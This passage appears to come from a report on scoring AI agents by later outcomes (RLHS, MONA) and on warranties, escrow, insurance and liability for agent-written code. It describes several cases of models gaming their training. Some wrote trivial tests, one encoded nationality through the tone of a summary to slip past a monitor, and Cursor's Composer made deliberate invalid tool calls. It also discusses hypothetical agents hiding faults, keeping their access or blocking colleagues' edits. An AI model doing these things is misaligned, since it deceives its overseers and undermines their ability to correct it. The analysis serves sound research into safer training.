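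A simulation can supply the consequences without the wait. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, start from the fact that people who rate advice straight away are rating how well they expect it to turn out, and the advice itself shapes that expectation. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows the judge a likely outcome first:

1. A chatbot advises a simulated customer who is choosing between three products.
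2. The customer buys one or none.
3. A separate model of the world reveals the outcome, such as whether the television has the 8K resolution the customer wanted.
4. A judge compares two such conversations with the outcomes known, and training favours the better one.

The chatbot can still persuade the customer to buy the wrong television, but what it says doesn't change whether the television has 8K resolution. Even a simulator that is sometimes wrong gives the chatbot no reason to lie, as long as the simulator's errors don't depend on what the chatbot said.

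A language model simulated the customer, the judge and the world during training, but Liang and colleagues then tested the chatbots with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. They scored a purchase at −1 if it did not meet the customer's requirement, and otherwise at the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid. Paying $500 when the cheapest suitable option cost $400 scores 0.8, and buying nothing scores zero.

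| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction just after the decision (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction once the outcome was known (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Anyone who compared the two chatbots at purchase would have thought them equally good. That is strong evidence against scoring an agent only on results up to sign-off, at least for advice about facts the customer cannot see. However, the shopping task was easy to simulate, and Liang and colleagues accept that long chains of cause and effect will need something more elaborate. For the rounding code, a provider could run a month of invoices through each attempt before scoring it, but this would help only if some of those invoices had several charges.

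### Approving each step

An agent scored on later results also has a reason to influence those results, including in ways nobody wanted. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use "reward hacking" to mean behaviour that scores well but that the agent's designers would reject. They worry most about hacks that take several steps, because an early step can weaken the checks on a later one.

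Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise its immediate reward plus all the reward expected later. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, drops the later reward. The agent chooses the action that maximises:

immediate reward + approval

Approval is a judge's estimate of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task, made without seeing what the step leads to. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the judge recognises as sensible.

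Suppose a coding agent writes its own tests and then code to pass them. Thorough tests earn 0.8, and the code then earns 0.5 because it fails some of them. Weaker tests that check only a single charge earn 0.7, and the code then earns a perfect 1.0. Ordinary training uses the total reward, which is 1.3 with the thorough tests and 1.7 with the weak ones, so the agent learns to write weak tests. MONA rewards the test-writing step only for the tests themselves, 0.8 against 0.7, so the agent learns to write thorough ones.

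Farquhar and colleagues ran an experiment much like this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The judge scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer. It then wrote code that passed those tests but did badly on a separate set of good ones. With MONA, which used the same judge, the model got a lower training score but wrote better code.

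In another experiment, the model had to summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone, describing a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality.

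The trick came back when the researchers based approval on results. They had a frozen copy of the model finish each application and scored the summary by the outcome. The model in training soon learned to write summaries whose tone steered the frozen copy, so limiting the agent to one step at a time no longer prevented the trick once approval depended on outcomes.

An agent trained with MONA will not learn a good strategy that its judge fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first took for a blunder. MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that looks up the expected test answers instead of calculating them. If the judge thinks single-charge tests are good enough, the agent will learn to treat them as good enough too. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues presented MONA as preparation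 for far more capable systems and did not recommend it for the systems of the time.

### Whether the two methods conflict

The two sets of results are compatible because a different measure was faulty in each. In the shop, the outcome score measured what customers wanted, but the ratings they gave before they knew the outcome were faulty. In the loan test, the outcome score was faulty because it rewarded decisions based on nationality. Judging work in hindsight corrects for a judge's wrong expectations, while step-by-step approval protects against an outcome measure that is wrong or that the agent can influence.

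Researchers still disagree about what to rely on as agents improve. Farquhar and colleagues note that RLHS addresses flattery, which takes only one step, and they regard their loan result as an example of how hindsight can fail. They think it will be safer to judge steps in advance and deal with single-step cheating by other means. The shopping study can't settle this, because its short conversations gave the chatbot little room for a multi-step scheme.

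For a principal or provider, the choice depends on whether the agent can manipulate the measurement. The agent can't tamper with a separate program that recalculates invoice totals, so it seems safe to score the agent on that program's results. A count of customer complaints is a much worse basis, because an agent with access to the support desk could keep the count low by issuing small credits without explanation or by making invoices harder to check.

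The company can also learn from results without scoring the agent on them. After the rounding error, it could tell its reviewers to approve billing tests only if they include invoices with several charges. The results then influence the agent slowly, through a person who can ask whether they mean what they seem to.

### An agent that never finishes checking

An agent that wants its finished work to stay correct might never treat the work as finished. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, a talk at Google, illustrates this with the enchanted broom that Mickey Mouse orders to fill a cauldron. The slides in Soares's *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI* give the broom a score of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, and have it pick roughly the action with the highest expected score. Even with a task that seems this limited,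 a broom that is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full can still raise its expected score by becoming surer, and will use any spare resources to do so.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same argument about a machine whose goal is to make a million paperclips. The goal is finite, but the machine can never be completely certain that it has made a million, so it always has a reason to count again.

An agent that had corrected the rounding code could reduce its remaining doubt in several ways. It could recalculate more invoices, which is harmless apart from the expense. It could also keep its access to the billing service in case it needed to make a repair, or block a colleague's new discount because any edit might break the totals. The last two would be bad for the company, which needs to be able to end the agent's access and change its own code.

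The argument assumes an agent that compares actions by their expected score and pursues even tiny gains. It is not clear that current agents work this way, and some in the vending machine tests gave up while there was still work to do. But training on distant results could strengthen whatever behaviour protects those results. Farquhar and colleagues give a toy example in which a program should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it sees the box go in. Programs trained to consider only the next step or so did as intended, but those trained to look further ahead learned to block the camera with one box so they could score with both.

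People have proposed three kinds of remedy. One is to penalize the agent for continued action. Suppose the agent gets 1,000 points if its work stays correct, there is a 0.1% chance that it won't, and each check halves that chance. The next check adds 0.5 points to the agent's expected reward, and the ones after it add 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625. If the penalty is 0.1 points per check, the agent makes three more checks and stops.

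A penalty on the agent's actions works only if it reflects the harm each action does. Removing every colleague's permission to edit the billing service is a single action, and it might reduce the agent's doubt more than a hundred checks would. The penalty would have to be much higher for actions that restrict other people, and somebody would have to identify those actions in advance.

A time limit avoids some of this, but it has to apply to both the agent's access and its score. If access ends on Friday but the score depends on every future invoice, the agent has a reason to leave something behind on Thursday, such as a scheduled program that reverses later edits. If the score counts only invoices up to the first month-end run, the agent gains nothing by protecting the code after that run. It could still interfere before then, and it would have no incentive to get the annual statements right.

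The third remedy is to write the agent's duty as a rule of conduct: run last month's charges through the old and new code, report any difference, and stop. The agent completes this duty by taking those steps, whether or not the code stays correct. If it doubts that it followed the rule properly, it can check the log. A judge can approve the agent's conduct without waiting for the outcome, so the rule is easy to combine with MONA.

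Rules seem the best basis for an agent's own duties after sign-off, with a time limit on its access as a backup, although a rule, like a separate monitor, covers only what its author thought of. The company and the deployer can take on the open-ended goal of keeping the code working, because they can weigh it against everything else they care about.

### Penalties that reward silence

Scoring an agent on later results often means penalising the defects that people find. The agent can avoid the penalty by making fewer mistakes or by keeping its mistakes from being found.

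Suppose an agent knows about a fault in its delivered work. If it says nothing, somebody discovers the fault with probability h, and the agent then loses P points. If it reports the fault itself, it loses R points. Reporting is the better choice only when:

R < h × P

With h = 0.5 and P = 100, the penalty for a reported fault must be below 50. If the chance of discovery is only 5%, the penalty must be below 5. Latent defects are by definition hard to find, so the penalty for a reported fault must be lowest for the faults that a company most needs its agent to report. If silence scores better on average, training makes it more common, even if the agent never does this calculation.

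Setting R to zero would remove the motive to hide a fault, but also much of the reason to avoid one. Suppose taking extra care loses the agent 2 points and lowers the chance of a fault by 10 percentage points. An agent that reports all its faults will take that care only if R is above 20. Any penalty between 20 and 50 then encourages both care and honesty. If h drops to 0.15, the upper limit falls to 15, which is below the 20 needed to encourage care, so no penalty can encourage both.

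The company could restore the gap by raising P, but a larger penalty also gives the agent more reason to make discovery less likely, for example by deleting a log. Raising h with a monitor that the agent doesn't control is safer. The company could also reward care directly by scoring whether the tests included invoices with several charges.

An agent can easily learn to avoid a penalty, as Cursor found when training Composer. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool. Composer learned to make invalid requests on purpose when it was likely to fail, since a discarded example could not count against it. Cursor fixed this by counting those requests as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose points for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues noticed the falling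 number of edits and changed the score.

A score can discourage honesty even when nobody has set a penalty for it. Feng and colleagues used a training method that compares several attempts at the same problem and makes everything in the worse attempts less likely, including a truthful statement that the attempt failed. This worked against failure reports in all 517 relevant groups of attempts. When they shielded the admission from the score in three pairs of runs, the share of failures that the model admitted rose by 0.19 on average. Admission rates also varied widely between training runs, but the score's effect on admissions does not explain why they differed so much, because larger experiments did not find that shielding reliably made the runs more alike.

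A provider could apply the same idea to errors discovered after handoff by scoring each session separately. The session that wrote the rounding code would lose points for the fault, and the later session that found it would lose nothing for reporting it. The reward for a report should be small and depend on its accuracy, because a large one would give agents a reason to plant faults and then find them. This separation is possible in training but much harder in business, where the deployer that reports a defect usually has to pay for it.

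## Warranties, escrow and insurance for agent work

Whether a deployer has to pay for a defect depends mostly on what it promised. Without a warranty on the rounding code, the billing company will probably bear most of the cost.

### Who can make the promise

An agent can't give a warranty, because a warranty is worthless unless the customer can make somebody pay. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (Dickinson Wright, 2026) points out that nobody can sue, fine or jail an agent. Legal personality would not solve this by itself, since an agent without money could lose a lawsuit and still pay nothing. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) adds that legal obligations would not give an agent a reason to care about breaking them.

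An agent might still commit its deployer to a warranty, for example by telling the engineer, "I guarantee this code for 90 days." Dickinson Wright explains that under a uniform law adopted by nearly every US state, a contract made by software can bind the company using it, even if no person reviewed the deal. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline to what its chatbot had told a customer. A deployer that doesn't want to offer warranties should therefore stop its agent from promising them and tell customers that the agent has no authority to do so.

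A promise to cover defects in an agent's work has to come from a deployer, a provider or an insurer. The deployer knows the customer and sets the price of the job, but a small deployer may have closed down by the time a defect appears. The provider rarely knows how much a particular change is worth to the company that uses it. An insurer has money set aside for claims, but it will offer cover only if it can estimate the risk.

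### What vendors promise now

Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, which apply to businesses that use or build on its models, Anthropic provides outputs "as is", with no warranty that they are accurate or error-free. The customer must judge whether an output suits its purpose and whether a person should review it. Anthropic accepts no liability for lost profits and other indirect losses, and limits its liability for most other losses to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months.

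An outside deployer that offers its own warranty risks paying claims that it can't recover from Anthropic. If it paid Anthropic $50,000 last year and its customers now claim $450,000 for faulty code, it could recover at most $50,000. It would probably recover nothing, because Anthropic never promised that the code would be correct.

Other companies' terms are similar. OpenAI's business terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to such documents, don't guarantee that OpenAI will correct defects. ConductAtlas also reports that OpenAI changed its terms on 30 September 2026 to cover Dots, its always-on agents. Under these terms, users must give the agents clear instructions, set limits and monitor what the agents do, and are liable for the agents' transactions. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* reports that Meta's terms make business customers entirely responsible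 for AI errors from 30 October 2026.

Cursor's terms of 13 August 2026 make the user responsible for evaluating the agent's suggestions. Farrag and Saber think that, on an ordinary reading, the user stays responsible even after delegating the evaluation to Cursor's own automatic approval product. A company could therefore have Cursor check the agent's work and still bear the loss if the check was wrong.

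*Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), a study of the terms of generative AI services, found that the terms only listed what users may not do and never described what the service was suitable for. A warranty of fitness needs a stated purpose, so a vendor would have to say what its agent is good at before guaranteeing the results.

Some terms go further and have the customer give up claims in advance. Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns* reports that OpenAI narrowed one such release on 18 November 2026, after lawyers questioned it. The release now covers claims that arise from a business's own agent on the service. A customer who merges an agent's work gives up few claims for unknown faults, but a clause like this could release those claims before the agent has done any work.

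Providers do take responsibility for output in one area, intellectual property. Anthropic will defend paying customers against claims that an output infringes somebody's rights, and its usual liability cap doesn't apply. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) contain a similar promise for businesses that use its API. Both promises have conditions. Treude notes that OpenAI's enterprise customers lose this protection if they disabled or ignored relevant safety features. A warranty against defects could work the same way. It could cover the rounding code only if the customer compared old and new totals before its first month-end run.

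Treude also found that these terms rarely appear in the products, so developers may see them only when they open an account. The engineer who merged the rounding code may not have known that the company was taking on all the risk.

A few vendors charge by results, which protects the buyer less than a guarantee would. Intercom launched its customer-service agent, Fin, in 2023 at 99 cents for each conversation it resolved, and counted a conversation as resolved if the customer left without asking for more help. The buyer doesn't pay for conversations that visibly fail. But if Fin gave a customer a wrong answer and the customer believed it, the buyer would still pay the 99 cents and have to deal with any later complaint.

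### Holding the fee until the work passes

Escrow gives the customer some protection without relying on the vendor's promise. A third party holds the fee and releases it only when agreed conditions hold. Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, propose an escrow system for agents called the Agentic Risk Standard. For an ordinary job, it works as follows:

1. The client and the agent's operator sign an agreement that sets the task, the fee, the acceptance criteria, the method of checking and the deadlines.
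2. The client pays the fee into escrow.
3. The agent delivers the work, with a reference to evidence that it is complete.
4. An evaluator compares the evidence with the criteria.
5. If the work passes, the operator gets the fee. If not, the client gets it back. The job then closes.

Some jobs also require the client to hand over money before anyone can check the result. In one example, a client wants an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars for a $2 fee. An underwriter offers to cover the $10 for a 20-cent premium if the agent's operator locks up $1 as collateral. If a covered failure occurs, the client files a claim and the underwriter pays the loss up to the policy limit. A client who declines the cover must explicitly accept the full risk before the job can proceed.

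Hua and colleagues mention subtle errors in production code as one reason for their design, but the design would do little about the rounding error. The billing company gives the agent no money to use, so the job would probably be an ordinary one, with only the fee in escrow. The evaluator would run the single-charge tests, the code would pass, and the job would close about three weeks before the wrong invoices went out. Only underwritten jobs allow claims, and even then the evaluator's verdict determines whether a claim is eligible.

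Proof-Carrying Contracts replace the evaluator with a mathematical proof. The agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which holds the escrow and controls all the agent's tools. Before each action, the agent must supply a proof that the action will follow the contract's rules, and the Airlock blocks any action whose proof is invalid. When the agent proves that the contract's goal holds, the Airlock releases the fee without anyone's approval. If the deadline comes first, it refunds the client.

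Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a family that hires a travel agency's agent to book three hotel nights and obtain a visa. The agency's fee is €300, the agent may spend up to €2,000 on travel, and every hotel must be rated at least 7 out of 10. When the agent tries to collect the fee while the visa is still pending, the Airlock blocks the payment. Some conditions, such as the hotel ratings, need judgement, so the two sides choose an AI model and a prompt in advance and agree to treat its verdict as true.

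This method could have caught the rounding error if the company had set the goal that, for every possible list of charges, the new code gives the same total as adding the charges and then rounding. No valid proof of that exists for the faulty code, so the agent could not have collected its fee until it corrected the mistake. If the goal had instead been "all existing tests pass", the agent could easily have proved it, and the Airlock would have paid despite the error. Ciliberto and colleagues accept that enforcing a contract cannot fix one whose terms are wrong.

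The contract also becomes inactive once the Airlock has paid. If a hotel cancelled the family's booking the next day, the agency would keep its €300.

| Design | What releases the fee | What happens if a fault appears three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic Risk Standard, ordinary job | An evaluator passes the work | Nothing, because the job has closed |
| Agentic Risk Standard, underwritten job | An evaluator passes the work | The client can claim only if the agreed period is still open and the failure is one the policy covers |
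| Proof-Carrying Contracts | The agent proves the goal | Nothing, because the contract is inactive |

### Adding a holdback

Either design could cover the first month-end run if the company held back part of the fee, as building owners often do with contractors. On a $200 job, the company could release $160 when the code passes its first check and the other $40 after a program compares the month-end totals. In a proof-carrying contract, the second payment could have its own goal, namely that the comparison found no mismatch.

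The agreement also has to specify what happens if nobody runs the second check. If the $40 goes back to the company at the deadline, the company can save money by delaying the check. It would be fairer to pay the deployer at the deadline unless the company has reported a mismatch.

A holdback costs little for a deployer that can borrow. If the deployer completes 10,000 such jobs a month and waits a month for each $40 holdback, customers owe it $400,000 at any time. Borrowing that amount at 10% annual interest costs $40,000 a year, or about 33 cents a job. A small deployer may not be able to borrow that much, though.

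The main weakness of a holdback is that it can be much smaller than the loss. If the month-end run produced 3,000 wrong invoices that cost $2 each to correct, the company would lose $6,000 and get $40 back. It could recover the rest only if someone with enough money had promised to pay for defects reported during a claims period after the holdback is released.

### Pricing a warranty

A deployer can estimate what that promise would cost for each job with three numbers:

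expected cost = d × s × L

Here d is the chance of a defect, s is the share of defects that customers claim for, and L is the average loss per claim. Suppose d is 4.5%, the share of merged agent changes with a verified fix within 30 days. If customers claim for 40% of defects and the average loss is $500, the warranty costs:

0.045 × 0.4 × $500 = $9

That seems affordable on a $200 job, but s may not stay at 40%. If the deployer tells customers about every fault it finds, they might claim for 90% of defects, which would raise the cost to $20.25. A deployer that sets its price assuming 40% will then lose money by disclosing faults, much like an agent that loses points for reporting its own.

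Rare, large losses cause larger errors in the estimate. Suppose one job in 10,000 also causes a $1 million loss, perhaps by corrupting a year of payment records. This adds $100 to the expected cost of every job, over ten times as much as all the ordinary claims. After 1,000 jobs, there is about a 90% chance that the deployer's own records contain no such loss, so the deployer might charge $9 for a warranty with an expected cost of $109.

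It could instead limit each claim to $5,000. The rare loss would then add only 50 cents to the cost of each job. But the customer would bear the other $995,000 of a loss that could put it out of business, the kind people most need insurance for.

Claims can also arrive together. At 10,000 jobs a month, the deployer should expect 180 claims, costing $90,000. If defects were independent, it would rarely see more than 220 claims. But if one model does all the work, an update that introduces a rounding mistake could affect hundreds of customers at once.

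Suppose nine months in ten bring 100 claims and the tenth brings 900. The average is still 180, so the expected cost is still $9 a job. If the deployer charges $11.70 a job, 30% more than that, it gains $67,000 in a normal month and loses $333,000 in a bad one. It needs five normal months to save enough for one bad month. If it starts with no reserves, there is a 41% chance that a bad month comes before then and leaves it unable to pay.

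Selling more warranties would not fix this. With ten times as many jobs, independent defects would average out better, but a bad month would be ten times as expensive. An insurer could cover deployers that use different models, or limit the total it pays for any one cause. Covering different models helps only if they don't share the same weaknesses, and a limit leaves customers to bear part of the loss.

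Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs in which clients handed over money in advance and could buy insurance. The underwriter set each premium by multiplying the estimated chance of failure by the amount that collateral would not cover, then adding a margin. With no margin, it lost $1,412, even though it knew each job's true chance of failure. Their formulas imply that such an underwriter breaks even on average, so this loss was probably bad luck. But an insurer needs a margin to survive bad luck, and with a 10% margin the underwriter made $3,419.

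Clients bought cover for 44.6% of jobs when there was no margin, but for only 12.6% when the margin was 100%. Underestimating the risk was much worse for the underwriter. When it missed every risk, cover was free, clients took it for 82% of jobs, and the underwriter ended $67,483 below zero. High demand for cover can therefore be a sign that an insurer has set its price too low. The simulation treated each job's success or failure as independent, so it does not test what would happen if one model's mistake affected many jobs.

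Governments could require insurance for the largest losses. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports on a discussion in Washington about applying ideas from the Price-Anderson Act, a US law on nuclear accidents, to catastrophic AI risks. Under that law, each reactor operator buys its own insurance, and all operators contribute if an accident costs more than one operator's policy covers. A similar pool for AI could pay for a disaster that would bankrupt a single deployer, but it would be a very expensive way to cover small losses such as two-cent billing errors.

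### Duties that a contract cannot remove

Some duties apply whatever the vendor's terms say. In the EU, a product liability law, Directive 2024/2853, covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. People harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving carelessness, and no contract can exclude or limit that right.

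The directive also extends liability past the sale. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a safety update, and that was within its control. A manufacturer counts as having control while it can still supply updates, so if it stops correcting dangerous faults during that time, it may have to pay for the harm that follows. It generally isn't liable for harm caused by an owner who failed to install an update.

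Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm:

- death, physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property other than the defective product itself, unless the owner uses that property only for work
- loss or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work

The billing company and its overcharged customers could not use the directive, because their losses are purely financial, but a patient injured by an infusion pump could. The pump's manufacturer would be liable even if an agent had written the faulty code, and could not use its own engineer's approval of that code as a defence. The right to claim normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years for injuries that were slow to appear.

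It is less clear when the company behind the agent would be liable. The directive's introductory text says that mere source code is information, not a product, so a court might treat code that an agent hands over differently from finished software. Control may also matter, because a provider that keeps updating its coding tool still controls the tool but has no obvious control over code in a customer's system once the agent's access has ended. The directive also exempts free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially.

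A second EU law, Directive 2019/770, comes closer to a duty to maintain. It requires businesses that sell digital content or services to consumers to tell them about, and supply, the updates needed to keep the product working as it should. This duty lasts for the length of a subscription or, for a single sale, as long as a consumer could reasonably expect. A contract can't remove it. A consumer can agree to a product that falls short of the normal standard, but only if the seller points out the specific shortcoming and the consumer accepts it expressly and separately. Merging code would not meet that test. The directive protects only people who buy for purposes outside their work, though, so the billing company could not rely on it.

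US law has a duty closer to the auditor's. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, from the same series as the Restatement of Agency, says that a seller may have to warn buyers after a sale if a reasonable person would do so. This depends on four conditions:

- the seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm to people or property
- it can identify the people at risk, who probably don't know about the danger
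- it can reach them with a warning they can act on
- the risk is serious enough to justify the effort of warning them

The commentary on this rule says that constantly monitoring products in use would usually be too burdensome. A seller therefore has to act on warning signs but seldom has to look for them. Online software makes the second and third conditions easier to meet, because a provider usually has an account record for every customer and can message all of them in minutes.

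Not every state recognises this duty, and it is unclear how far courts will treat software as a product. Dickinson Wright cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a federal court allowed product liability claims against an AI chatbot company to proceed. The duty covers harm to people and property, so it probably would not require a warning about two-cent overcharges. If an agent had put the same dosing error into several manufacturers' pumps, its deployer would have a much stronger reason to warn every manufacturer, whatever its contracts said.

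### The proposed US law on agents

On 1 October 2026, US senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill specifically about agents. Congress had not passed it when Dickinson Wright published its article on 9 November.

Despite its name, the bill covers only hacking. Federal computer crime law generally requires proof that someone acted knowingly or intentionally, which is hard to show against a company that did not know what its agent was doing. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply parts of that law to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards on an agent that they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. Federal and state attorneys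 general could also sue to stop such conduct.

The bill would not make anyone pay for the wrong invoices, because a rounding error is not hacking. It might apply if the company had ended the agent's access and the agent broke back into the billing service to repair its work. A deployer that let its agents break in this way could be liable for the damage even if the new rounding code was correct.
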